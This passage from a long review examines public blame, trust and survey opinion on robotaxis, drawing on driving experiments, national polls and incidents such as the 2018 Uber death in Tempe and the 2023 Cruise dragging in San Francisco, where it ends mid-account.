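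Each participant read nine stories, in which the driver was either always a professional or always an autonomous system. The researchers described both as having "an impeccable safety record". In the first experiment, with 129 people, the vehicle crossed a broken white line, which is legal in the UK if the driver judges it safe. In the second, with 152 people, it crossed solid double white lines, which the stories presented as illegal. Some situations were urgent, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and others were not, such as a slow cyclist ahead. Depending on the group, the stories ended either in collisions with minor injuries or in near misses.

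For illegal manoeuvres, participants blamed the machine more than the human, with average ratings of 4.54 and 3.86 out of 10. The gap is again about 0.37 standard deviations, although here each person's rating is an average over nine stories. For legal manoeuvres, the overall difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .052). Participants blamed the machine more in urgent situations (p = .005), but the difference was not significant in calmer ones (p = .535).

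Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a legal manoeuvre is plainly necessary, people judge how well the driver carried it out, and expect a machine to react faster and steer more precisely than a human. When the manoeuvre is illegal, the researchers suggest, people may ask whether the driver should have attempted it, and they expect machines to follow rules. The data don't support the researchers' implication that people blamed machines less than humans for legal manoeuvres in calm situations.

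This result also fits poorly with the easy-errors explanation. An urgent situation is usually harder for an ordinary driver to handle because it leaves less time to react. If people were especially harsh when a machine failed at something a person could manage, the gap should have been larger in the calm situations.

Blame depended more on the outcome than on who was driving. After illegal manoeuvres, average blame was 5.49 if the vehicle crashed and 2.90 if it narrowly avoided a crash, a difference almost four times as large as the gap between machine and human. The gap between machine and human did not differ significantly between crashes and near misses. In an earlier study, Zhang and colleagues found that participants blamed the machine more than the human only after collisions, so it remains unclear whether a robotaxi that behaves oddly but hits nothing gets more blame than a human would.

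#### Blame for staying in the lane

In the third experiment, with 171 people, the vehicle obeyed the solid lines and either braked or waited. Participants again blamed the machine more than the human, although the researchers had predicted that people would excuse the machine because they think of machines as rule-followers. People therefore blamed the machine more whether it crossed the lines or stayed behind them, though different participants judged the two choices. A company may be unable to avoid the extra blame just by programming its cars to be more cautious.

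#### A larger gap in trust

The gap in trust was about one standard deviation, much larger than the gap in blame. The table shows how much participants would trust the same driver to operate safely in future, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Manoeuvre | Human driver | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 7.29 | 5.17 | 2.12 |
| Illegal | 6.17 | 3.94 | 2.23 |

Trust was about 1.1 points lower for the human and 1.2 points lower for the machine when the manoeuvre was illegal. The comparison is only suggestive because these are separate groups of participants, but people seem to trust the machine less by a fixed amount, in addition to reacting to the kind of mistake. If they penalised machines more than humans for easy errors, the gap in trust would instead grow as the mistake got worse. However, the experiments varied whether the manoeuvre was legal, not how easy the situation was.

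Much of the trust gap may have existed before anyone read about a crash. Before reading the legal stories with a machine driver, participants rated their general trust in driverless cars at 3.80 out of 10. Afterwards, they rated it at 4.69. The increase was significant among those who read about near misses, but trust did not change significantly among those who read about nine collisions in a row.

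Participants who read about illegal manoeuvres that ended in collisions said they were significantly less likely to use a driverless car, whereas collisions after legal manoeuvres had no significant effect. This is some evidence that the kind of failure can affect intended use as well as blame. But a car that breaks the law is not necessarily making an easy error, since it may be doing what a sensible human driver would do.

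### When blame follows the broken norm

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that participants did not blame machines more than humans. In three studies with 628 participants in total, they described cases in driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to a harmful outcome. Participants blamed an agent more when it had violated a norm than when it had conformed, and this difference was about the same for humans and machines.

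The conflict with the other studies is more likely due to differences in design than to chance alone. With about 200 people per study, a gap of 0.37 standard deviations would probably have shown up at least once. Meier and colleagues put a human and a machine in the same story, so participants could compare their conduct directly. Rachlinski and Wistrich's judges each saw only one kind of driver, and the flash of light left them no clear rule for judging that driver. When nobody has obviously done anything wrong, attitudes to machines can affect the verdict more.

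The broken-norm explanation doesn't easily account for Zhang and colleagues' results. Crossing solid white lines clearly breaks a rule, yet participants still blamed the machine more than the human. They may have held machines to a stricter norm about obeying traffic law, but then they should have excused the machine that stayed in its lane, and they didn't. Expecting machines both to follow rules and to find a way out of danger would explain both results, but the norm would then depend on whether a machine or a human is driving.

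Rachlinski and Wistrich describe another null result, from an experiment by Hong, Wang and Lanz. Participants read a fictional newspaper article in which a human driver or a driverless car either got a passenger with a pulmonary embolism to hospital or caused an accident that killed a passenger. They praised the car more than the human for the rescue, but blamed them equally for the death.

A gap in blame between human and machine drivers could also come from leniency towards humans. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* found that people generally judged human drivers' actions in road dilemmas to be more morally permissible than those of driverless cars. One explanation it offers is that people can imagine being the driver and having to make a split-second decision under pressure. If so, making machines seem less threatening wouldn't close the gap. Companies might have to explain why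 the situation was difficult for the machine, though this may not win much sympathy.

Meier and colleagues' studies are in one way closer to real robotaxi crashes than the experiments that find a gap in blame. In a typical crash, a human driver and a robotaxi each make decisions, and people can compare what they did. If people blame whoever breaks a norm, the public should side with the robotaxi when a distracted driver hits it.

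### Blame for crashes someone else caused

Another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind in about 78 of its 183 injury crashes, according to the estimate from the crash records. If people blame the robotaxi even for these crashes, which no one could reasonably call easy errors on its part, the accident mix matters much less than the easy-errors explanation implies.

Rachlinski and Wistrich describe two experiments in which people blamed the machine for someone else's mistake. In one, Liu, Du and Xu asked people to judge an accident involving either a self-driving or a human-driven car. Participants found the accident less acceptable when the car drove itself and thought the automated system deserved more responsibility, even if a third party had caused the accident. In the other, Waytz, Heafner and Epley put people in a driving simulator, where they had an accident that another car had clearly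 caused. Participants who drove themselves blamed the other car, but those using an autonomous driving feature blamed the feature.

The simulator result may exaggerate the extra blame machines receive, because people who have just been driving have an obvious reason to blame someone else, while people who let a machine drive have no need to defend it. A fairer test would compare the machine with a human chauffeur. Liu, Du and Xu's result avoids this problem because their participants only read about the accident.

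Counterfactual thinking can explain this blame if people compare the robotaxi with an ideal machine. When a speeding car hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light, people may imagine a better machine that would have detected the car and moved out of its path.

In Zhang and colleagues' collision stories, another road user contributed directly to the crash, for example by reversing out of a driveway. The text also told participants how things could have gone better if the vehicle hadn't crossed the line, so they didn't have to imagine an alternative themselves. After legal manoeuvres, participants still blamed the other road user more than the vehicle. Yet in urgent situations they blamed the machine more than a human driver who did the same thing. They seem to have recognized who caused the crash but still assigned extra blame to the machine.

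Meier and colleagues' third study is more encouraging for robotaxi companies. Blaming one agent more led people to blame the other less, whether the agent was human or machine. This implies that people would put most of the blame on a driver who crashes into an empty robotaxi at 98 mph. That is hard to reconcile with Liu, Du and Xu's finding, unless the human's share of the blame has to be very obvious before people blame the machine less.

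It may be reasonable to blame a self-driving car for a crash that someone else caused, but only if it could have avoided the crash. Koopman's example was a car that has time to stop for someone running a red light but doesn't. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that the judges may have expected self-driving cars to take more care than humans to avoid careless pedestrians.

Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, conclude that manufacturers are right to be concerned about liability. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite their expectation that lawyers will sue manufacturers in cases where they wouldn't sue a human driver. So far, the low rate of insurance claims against Waymo suggests otherwise. Claims don't show how courts would rule, but if people routinely held the robotaxi responsible for being hit, more of them would presumably have filed claims.

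### When a human shares the controls

The gap can reverse when a human and a machine share control of one car. Cosmos' *Blaming the driver in a 'driverless' car* describes an experiment by Awad and colleagues (2020) in which one driver was in charge and the other could intervene. If only one of them made a mistake, people tended to blame the human and the machine equally. If one made a bad decision and the other failed to correct it, people blamed the human much more, regardless of which had been in charge.

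*Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, offers the tentative explanation that the public doesn't yet see artificial intelligence as an agent that can decide freely. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest instead that people think the machine is the better driver, so a human who overrides it or supervises it poorly looks worse. The same high expectations would make the machine look worse when it fails alone. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) also concludes that the direction of the gap depends on the comparison, contrasting this experiment with Franklin and colleagues' study.

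Results vary even when the driver and the car share control. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that people held drivers responsible for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. But the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) describes a study of semi-autonomous cars in which people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the human driver.

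In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people divided blame for collisions between vehicles and pedestrians. When the vehicle was fully autonomous, they put little blame on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. They also blamed the government more when the crash was severe. Regulators may therefore get part of the blame for a severe robotaxi crash, which may give them a reason to respond strongly even when the overall crash rate is low.

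### Stakes, repetition and news coverage

Nobody in these experiments lost money, waited for compensation or had to get home. The judges knew that no one would pay the damages they set. In the damages experiment, 22% gave no figure, many because they wanted more information. In a real trial they would have much more, including the company's arguments about safety.

The safety records in these experiments also differed from the current one. Rachlinski and Wistrich told judges that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates, and Zhang and colleagues gave both drivers an impeccable record. Neither team tested how people respond when told that the machine has 82% fewer injury crashes. That information might reduce the penalty, or it might raise expectations and make each remaining crash seem less excusable. Rachlinski and Wistrich expect companies to struggle in court when they cite a better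 safety record, because earlier research suggests that judges don't readily excuse a defendant for having taken cost-effective precautions.

Repeated exposure to driverless cars could change the results too. Zhang and colleagues' participants read about nine crashes or near misses in roughly half an hour, with no uneventful trips in between, whereas most of a regular robotaxi passenger's trips are uneventful. Rachlinski and Wistrich think the bias they found may fade if driverless cars perform well and become common, but they also cite a warning that first impressions of automated driving could be hard to change.

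News coverage is harder to reproduce, because an experiment gives the human's crash and the machine's crash equal attention. Outside the laboratory, a modestly stronger reaction to each machine crash can combine with uneven coverage. If people react 1.7 times as strongly to a machine's crash, robotaxis would need 3.3 times as many reports per crash as human drivers (5.6/1.7), rather than 5.6 times as many, for the total reaction to be equal. The 1.7 comes from judges' decisions about liability, so this is an illustration, not an estimate of public opinion.

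A vehicle's behavior after a collision also substantially changed how people judged the collision itself in research by Krügel, Uhl and Balcombe, which Rachlinski and Wistrich cite. Participants thought an automated vehicle should stop, record the accident and call the police. The judges read nothing about what the taxi did after it hit the pedestrian, so their answers can't show how much more harshly they would have treated a car that drove on, or a company that hid the crash.

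## Surveys: how safe people think the cars are and how safe they want them to be

Surveys measure the opinions people already hold, mostly without having been in a driverless car, whereas the experiments measured reactions to crashes that participants had just read about. Surveys show how far perceived safety differs from measured safety and give some idea of what people fear, but they can't isolate the effect of easy errors.

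### Perceived safety and the crash records

YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) polled 1,112 US adult citizens from May 1 to 5, 2026. When asked which is currently safer to ride in, 65% chose a car driven by an average person and 7% chose a driverless car. Another 12% saw no difference, and 15% weren't sure.

Waymo's crash records, however, suggest that its cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) covered the IIHS finding of 68% fewer police-reportable crashes. YouGov asked about driverless cars in general, and other companies publish too little to show whether they match Waymo. Respondents could reasonably answer "not sure" for that reason, but it doesn't justify confidence that the average driver is safer.

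The break-even weights of 9 to 71 assume that people know crashes have fallen, but most people don't seem to believe they have. If easy errors cause distrust, they may do so by convincing people that driverless cars crash often, as the idea of signal value implies.

Respondents were less pessimistic about total casualties. 34% expected more deaths and injuries if driverless cars became widespread, 21% expected fewer, 16% expected no difference and 29% weren't sure. At least 31% (65 − 34) therefore thought the average driver safer but didn't expect widespread use to increase casualties. Some of them may expect the cars to improve first, since 51% thought driverless cars would be safer in 50 years than they are now. Londoners seem to have similarly mixed views. According to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most feel uncomfortable with the cars but tend to believe they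 will one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

#### Los Angeles and Texas

The University of Southern California's LABarometer survey (2026) covered 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February 20 and May 10, 2026. In the past year, 5% had used a driverless ride service and 28% had used one with a driver, such as Uber or Lyft. Only 9% rated driverless cars "safe" or "very safe" from accidents or injuries.

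Only 12% gave Uber and Lyft the same rating, which was not statistically different from the figure for Waymo, the county's only robotaxi operator. Only 27% gave it to private cars. Many residents seem to think Los Angeles traffic is dangerous whoever is driving. The researchers say it's unclear whether people distrust Waymo's technology or the way other drivers will react to it. Worrying about other drivers would be reasonable, because they often run into the back of Waymo's cars.

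"Safe" can also mean safe from harassment or crime. About 23% of residents rated driverless cars safe in this sense, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft. Nearly all of the difference came from women, 21% of whom rated driverless cars safe and 13% of whom rated Uber and Lyft safe. When people are asked only whether robotaxis are safe, their answers combine this judgment with their judgment of crash risk.

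FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) reported in June that 36% of people in Austin, 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston considered driverless cars safe. The poll came from a group called Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States, and FOX 4 gave neither the sample size nor the question wording, so these percentages deserve less weight than the others.

#### Britain and other countries

British opinion is at least as negative. On January 29, 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 adults whether cars with no human driver on board should be allowed on British roads, and 20% said yes and 62% said no. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

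*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) compared how comfortable people in 29 countries would be "being transported in a driverless car". On average, 57% chose a number from 0 to 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most, and people in the Philippines were the least comfortable. But differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes to AI, and the rest was between people in the same country.

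The fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, and few of the countries had robotaxis, so most respondents can't have been reacting to failures on their own streets. Some will have seen videos of failures elsewhere, though.

### Is opinion improving?

Broderick suggested in October 2026 that Americans may be warming to the cars. Surveys that repeat the same questions give this little support.

JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports an index of people's comfort with driverless cars and interest in buying one. The index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 39 in 2024 and 39 in April 2026, when the company surveyed 2,898 US vehicle owners. It did not rise between 2024 and 2026 even though the share of respondents who could correctly identify full automation grew from 43% to 58%.

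YouGov (2019) asked Americans how safe they would feel as pedestrians in a city that allowed self-driving cars. About 28% said safe and 60% said unsafe. In May 2026, the figures for a nearly identical question were 27% and 62%.

Opinion of driverless cars may have worsened on some measures. *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* (James) describes a Gallup poll from October 2025 in which 58% thought roads would be safest if all or most cars had human drivers, up from 47% in 2018. The share who favored only driverless cars fell from 18% to 13%. Meanwhile, the share who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%.

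Surveys by AAA, the American motoring association, and its research foundation found trust in self-driving cars rising recently but falling over a longer period. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the share of drivers who would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them rose from 9% to 13% in early 2025, although six in ten were still afraid. The longer-term results come from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). The foundation surveyed about 2,000 people a year and analyzed the answers of licensed drivers who said they had at least some understanding of automation. These drivers became less likely to trust Level 4 and Level 5 cars to reduce the chance of a crash, but came to trust Level 2 driver assistance more.

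The foundation also asked how comfortable people would be with full automation in different kinds of transport. Comfort fell for robotaxis, buses and private cars but rose for subways and trains, which a growing dislike of machines in general would not explain. People may doubt that machines can cope with streets in particular, where they have to predict what pedestrians and other drivers will do. Trains run on tracks and rarely have to do this.

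The foundation suggests that news coverage may have shaped opinion, and mentions robotaxis that passed stopped school buses, drove through active police scenes and made illegal U-turns. Most of these are easy errors, so the suggestion, if correct, would support the easy-errors explanation. But it is a guess, because the survey didn't ask what respondents had seen or heard.

### Riding in the cars and sharing the road with them

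People can refuse to ride in a robotaxi, but they can't easily avoid encountering one as pedestrians. In its May 2026 poll, YouGov asked how safe people would feel in each role, with and without driverless cars. The table combines the "somewhat unsafe" and "very unsafe" responses.

| Role | Unsafe with driverless cars | Unsafe with only human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 61% | 12% | 49 points |
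| Pedestrian | 62% | 26% | 36 points |
| Driver | 58% | 21% | 37 points |

People felt about equally unsafe with driverless cars in all three roles. The increase over human-driven cars was largest for passengers. This fits betrayal aversion better than dread, since dread should make people worry most about those who never agreed to the risk. The comparison is rough because a passenger depends on the driverless car for the whole trip, while a pedestrian in the same city may not meet one all day.

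In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala also found similar levels of comfort across roles in a survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. About 25% would be comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, 22% walking or cycling near one and 25% driving alongside one. Only 16% would be comfortable sharing a ride in one with strangers, a drop that reflects discomfort with the strangers more than with the car.

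People who don't ride in driverless cars can fear them too, so fear can affect permission to operate as well as sales. In Britain, 23% told YouGov they would be willing to be a passenger, close to the 20% who would allow the cars at all. In the US poll, 51% opposed driverless taxis in their own city or town and 31% supported them, while 55% would not want to ride and 36% would or already had. Few people seem unwilling to ride themselves but willing to let others.

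In February 2026, 71% of US adults told Pew Research Center they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). But in Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025), only 56% said they were unlikely to try a service such as Waymo. Although the surveys took place seven months apart, the difference in results suggests that some people would ride despite their discomfort.

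Trust also depends on what the car is carrying. JD Power found that 54% of respondents had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31% had high trust in one to transport children. The car's accident mix is the same on both trips, but people demand more of the car when they have more to lose.

### Riders and non-riders

Few Americans have ridden in a driverless car, and the estimates depend partly on how the question is worded. Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether people ever ride in a driverless car, which it defined as one that "drives itself without a driver", and 5% said yes. Batur and Pendyala asked whether people had ridden in an "autonomous vehicle" and got 7%, and Gallup got 10%. Some of the people who said yes in the last two surveys may have been thinking of a friend's car with driver assistance.

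Riders are much more positive in every survey. Pew found that 40% of riders and 5% of non-riders would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car. Batur and Pendyala got 72% and 21%, but they also counted people who were only "somewhat comfortable". In *Robotaxis vs. Rideshare Vehicles*, JD Power reported confidence levels of 76% for riders and 20% for the general population in 2024, and concluded that people become more confident after just one ride.

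Riders' more positive views don't show that riding changes people's minds. People who are terrified of driverless cars won't book one, so riders would be more positive than non-riders even if riding had no effect. Riders also differ from non-riders in other ways that go with favorable opinions. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a driverless car, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. The share was 10.2% among men, 4.1% among women and 18.1% among people with graduate degrees.

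For this self-selection to explain the whole gap, comfortable people would have to be about eight times as likely as everyone else to take a ride, which is quite possible for a service that nobody has to use. This estimate uses the survey's figures and assumes that riding has no effect on comfort. With 7% of people having ridden, comfortable riders make up 0.07 × 0.72 = 5.0% of the population, and comfortable non-riders make up 0.93 × 0.21 = 19.5%. About 21% of comfortable people would therefore have ridden (5.0/24.5), compared with 2.6% of everyone else.

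Riding probably also teaches people something, since passengers see how the car handles traffic. But with so few riders, the effect on national opinion is small. Even if riding caused the entire rise from 21% to 72%, it would have added only 0.07 × 51 = 3.6 points to the national figure.

Riding also seems not to change some opinions. About three in four people wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and as many thought communities should have a say in how transportation uses AI. Riders and non-riders were about equally likely to hold these views. After a good ride, people may believe that the car drives well and still want control over it.

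#### Cities with robotaxis

Comparing places avoids part of this problem, since residents see the cars whether or not they book one. In 2024, JD Power found that 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis were confident in the cars, 14 points above the general population. If anything, self-selection should lower this figure, because the most enthusiastic residents were already riders.

In *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, Kothari reports a similar gap from an Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report survey of more than 3,000 US consumers. In areas with Waymo service, 52% thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Among parents, 30% in service areas and 12% elsewhere would let their children ride in one.

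San Francisco has had robotaxis longer than most cities, and its residents are fairly positive about them. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* describes a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters in 2026. About 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% took a negative view and 39% had mixed feelings. The poll came after a power failure stranded Waymo's cars at dark intersections, so a very public easy error had not turned most voters against them. Opinion varied widely with politics, even though all the voters had seen the same cars make the same mistakes. Moderates were 54% in favor and 10% against, while progressives were 25% in favor and 30% against.

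However, companies may choose to operate in cities whose residents already like new technology. In YouGov's May poll, 40% of people in the West, where much of the service is, said they would feel safe as passengers, compared with 19% in the Northeast. A single survey can't show how much of that difference existed before the cars arrived. To find out, researchers would need to survey the same residents before and after a launch, or offer free rides to a random selection of them.

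Living among the cars may also lead people to judge each company separately, which would limit how far one company's failures damage another. In the Texas poll, Austin had the highest share of people who called driverless cars safe, but also the highest share who said Tesla should not operate its robotaxis there, at 73%, compared with 65% in Houston and 60% in Dallas. FOX 4 also quotes the group's claim that Tesla's service had at least 14 reported crashes in 800,000 miles. If respondents heard that figure before answering, it could have raised all three percentages, but it wouldn't explain why Austin's was highest.

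### Which failures worry people?

If easy errors drive distrust, people should mention them when they explain what worries them. Pollsters have barely given them the chance.

YouGov asked respondents to select the disadvantages of a driverless taxi from a list. The most common choices were "technical malfunctions" and job losses for human drivers (59% each), followed by difficulty handling unexpected situations (53%), the lack of human assistance (49%) and confusion about liability after accidents (40%). Only 13% chose overly cautious driving. In JD Power's survey, the leading concerns were personal safety (60%), handling emergencies (58%) and performance in challenging conditions such as bad weather and heavy traffic (51%).

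In a 2025 AAA Foundation survey, 80.6% of drivers were very or extremely concerned about a Level 5 car malfunctioning, 71.7% about its price, 68.1% about hacking and 61.4% about data privacy. The share concerned about malfunction was much lower for Level 2 driver assistance, at 47.2%. In Britain, 38% of the 2,000 adults surveyed by the comparison site Go.Compare worried about malfunctions, and some feared getting trapped inside, according to GB News' *Britons avoid driverless cars despite major brands launching trials across London soon* (2026).

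"Malfunction" is the most common worry on these lists and the vaguest. It could mean a failed sensor, a car that freezes at a traffic light that has lost power, or a car that drives into a parked truck. None of these questions distinguished between hitting a pedestrian, blocking an ambulance and getting hit from behind, so the answers are almost no evidence of which accident mix people would prefer.

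The more specific answers mostly concern situations that are hard for humans too, such as emergencies, storms and surprises. Taken at face value, these answers count against the easy-errors explanation. But they also fit Dreyfuss and Raux's theory of human projection, since people may name these situations because they find them hard themselves. Someone who expects a robotaxi to fail in a snowstorm will be more surprised when it fails at a stopped school bus, so they may revise their opinion more.

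In July 2023, JD Power surveyed 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco who had ridden in a robotaxi or seen one. Those who thought robotaxis drove worse than humans mentioned abrupt and unnecessary stopping, as well as causing collisions. Stopping for no reason is an error a human driver could easily avoid. Of these surveys, this one comes closest to covering the accident mix, but its sample is small, it is three years old, and the cars' software has changed a great deal since.

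Some opposition would remain however safe the cars became, because people also worry about job losses. Job losses tied with malfunctions as a concern in the US poll, and *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that Britons fear job losses most.

### How safe do people want the cars to be?

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, some for self-driving cars and others for human-driven ones. The researchers then compared the risk levels that the same share of people accepted for each type of car. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about 100 times lower than the current one.

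Human drivers would have had about 5.6 times as many injury crashes as Waymo over the same distance, so Waymo narrowly meets the first of these standards. To meet the second, it would need to have had about 10 injury crashes instead of 183.

The first standard also resembles the uniform penalty discussed earlier. Demanding that a driverless car be four to five times as safe is like counting each of its crashes four to five times as heavily as a human driver's. That would nearly cancel out Waymo's advantage, and a penalty of 100 would far outweigh it, even if people didn't care what kind of crash the cars had. But as in the airbag experiment, people may have been reacting to the idea of a machine causing harm without paying much attention to the exact risk.

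Streetsblog demands more for another reason. It argues that human drivers set such a low standard that a robotaxi could beat it and still be too dangerous. The same argument would support stricter rules for human drivers, so it isn't based on distrust of machines.

#### Believing oneself a better driver

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, proposed that people demand such safe driverless cars partly because they think they drive better than average. A car that is safer than the average driver then seems no safer than their own driving. In three studies with 4,566 participants, the researchers found that this belief and algorithm aversion made people reluctant to adopt driverless cars unless the cars met extremely high safety standards.

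YouGov's May 2026 poll allows a rough check, because it asked people to compare a driverless car both with an average driver and with themselves. Compared with their own driving, 72% thought the driverless car less safe and 8% thought it safer. Compared with the average driver, 65% thought it less safe and 7% thought it safer. The share who thought the driverless car less safe was therefore only about 7 percentage points higher when people compared it with themselves, and most respondents thought the human safer in both cases. In an earlier wave, 76% thought their own driving safer and 6% thought the driverless car safer. Confidence in one's own driving may have fallen slightly since then, though the change is within the range of sampling error.

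Most people can be safer than the average driver, because a few dangerous drivers raise the average crash rate. If ten people drive the same distance, and one causes half of the crashes while the others share the rest equally, each of those nine has 5.6% of the crashes instead of 10%. That makes them 44% safer than average. Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% below the human benchmark, so it would still be about a third of the nine drivers' rate. A driver would have to be more than 5.6 times as safe as the average to be safer than a Waymo. Some sober, attentive drivers on familiar roads may be, but probably not 72% of the population.

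### Would better statistics change people's minds?

Companies rely heavily on crash statistics to win trust, but many people seem not to have taken them in. When YouGov asked about the advantages of a driverless taxi, 45% chose not having to tip and only 17% chose fewer accidents.

Telling people the numbers may not be enough. Shariff and colleagues found the biases behind these safety demands hard to overcome, and suggested that advocates might be wrong to emphasize safety so much. Zhang and colleagues' participants still trusted the machine less than the human after reading that both had impeccable records, although the experiment had no comparison group without that information.

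The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report surveyed 2,081 Americans in March 2026. According to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 53% were unwilling to use robotaxis, and trust stayed limited even when respondents were asked to imagine that the cars were completely safe. Hawkins, transportation editor at The Verge, describes a similar reluctance in many polls, even when the evidence suggests that the cars could be much safer than human drivers.

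A completely safe car has no crashes of any kind, so if respondents accepted the premise, the accident mix can't explain their remaining distrust. They may have been thinking of privacy or drivers' jobs. Or they may not have believed in such a car, in which case their answers still reflected fears about safety.

People who have used robotaxis are much keener on them than the general public. In JD Power's 2024 study, 77% of riders said they would prefer a robotaxi to a ride-hailing car with a driver at the same cost. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 British adults, 85% chose the human driver when offered a similar choice at equal price and convenience. The riders had already chosen to get in a robotaxi, so this contrast also mixes the effect of experience with the effect of who chooses to ride.

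A better experiment would use Waymo's actual record and randomly assign people to four groups. The first would see no figures, and the second would learn that the cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The third would see the same figure with a note that in most of the remaining front-to-rear crashes, another driver hit the Waymo. The fourth would see the figure alongside the recalls for flooded roads and construction zones. If the third group trusted the cars more than the second, and the fourth trusted them less, the kind of failure would affect trust even among people who know the count.

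The source of the figures should vary too. Jeffrey Tumlin, San Francisco's former transportation chief, told the Chronicle that he has long questioned the companies' reports that their fleets make streets safer. In the Texas poll, at least 80% of people in each city wanted to require companies to report every collision to the government. Some people may discount the statistics because of who publishes them, and an independent study such as the one by IIHS might persuade them more than another release from Waymo.

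## Incidents since 2018 and what followed for opinion, use and permission to operate

Surveys measure how many people distrust driverless cars but rarely show why. Because incidents have dates, researchers can compare polls, ridership and permits before and after them.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't take a car off the road. NHTSA can investigate defects and push companies to issue recalls, which for driverless cars are usually software updates. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may drive without a human, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers.

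### The Uber death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo in which Uber had installed its own experimental driving system, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It wasn't driverless as defined here, because an operator sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed.

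The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph after both the system and the operator failed. Uber hadn't programmed the car to recognize and react to jaywalkers, according to investigators' documents reported by Fortune (2019). The NTSB found that the operator was looking down at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

This was a harder situation than a stopped truck in daylight. KQED reported that Herzberg wore dark clothing and was crossing hundreds of feet from the nearest crosswalk, on a stretch that streetlights didn't directly light. But the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, which implies that an attentive driver could have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reports that the board approved that finding 3–0 and criticized Uber for an "ineffective safety culture".

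Uber stopped its road tests, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The charging decision fits the experiments in which people put most of the blame on a human who fails to correct a machine's mistake. Arizona still allowed other companies to operate, and Waymo began charging for rides in the Phoenix area in December 2018.

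### Cruise in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. Three weeks later, California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced that the state had suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, effective immediately and with no end date. The crash, the car's movement afterwards and the company's account of it could each explain that decision.

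The crash itself is the least likely explanation for what followed. A human driver in a Nissan had started the accident, and the DMV's case against Cruise concerned what happened after the Cruise car's first impact. Cruise described that impact as unavoidable, but this is the company's own judgment. An alert driver who saw the Nissan hit someone might already have been braking.

The Cruise robotaxi dragged the pedestrian because its software mistook a frontal collision for a side impact and tried to pull over. Almost any human driver would have realized that she might be under the car. The DMV said that the maneuver increased the risk of further injury and that Cruise's cars might be unable to respond safely after hitting someone.

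The DMV accused Cruise of showing it a video that ended before the dragging, and said it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors. The firm found that by the morning after the crash, more than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging, including some who briefed officials that day. They didn't raise it in their first meetings with state and federal regulators.

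Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant to rely on the full video to inform officials, but that poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly. NHTSA received a copy within hours, and San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies saw the whole video and discussed the dragging with Cruise. The company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting reports that their car, not the Nissan, had caused the accident. They gave journalists only footage that stopped just before the robotaxi hit the woman.

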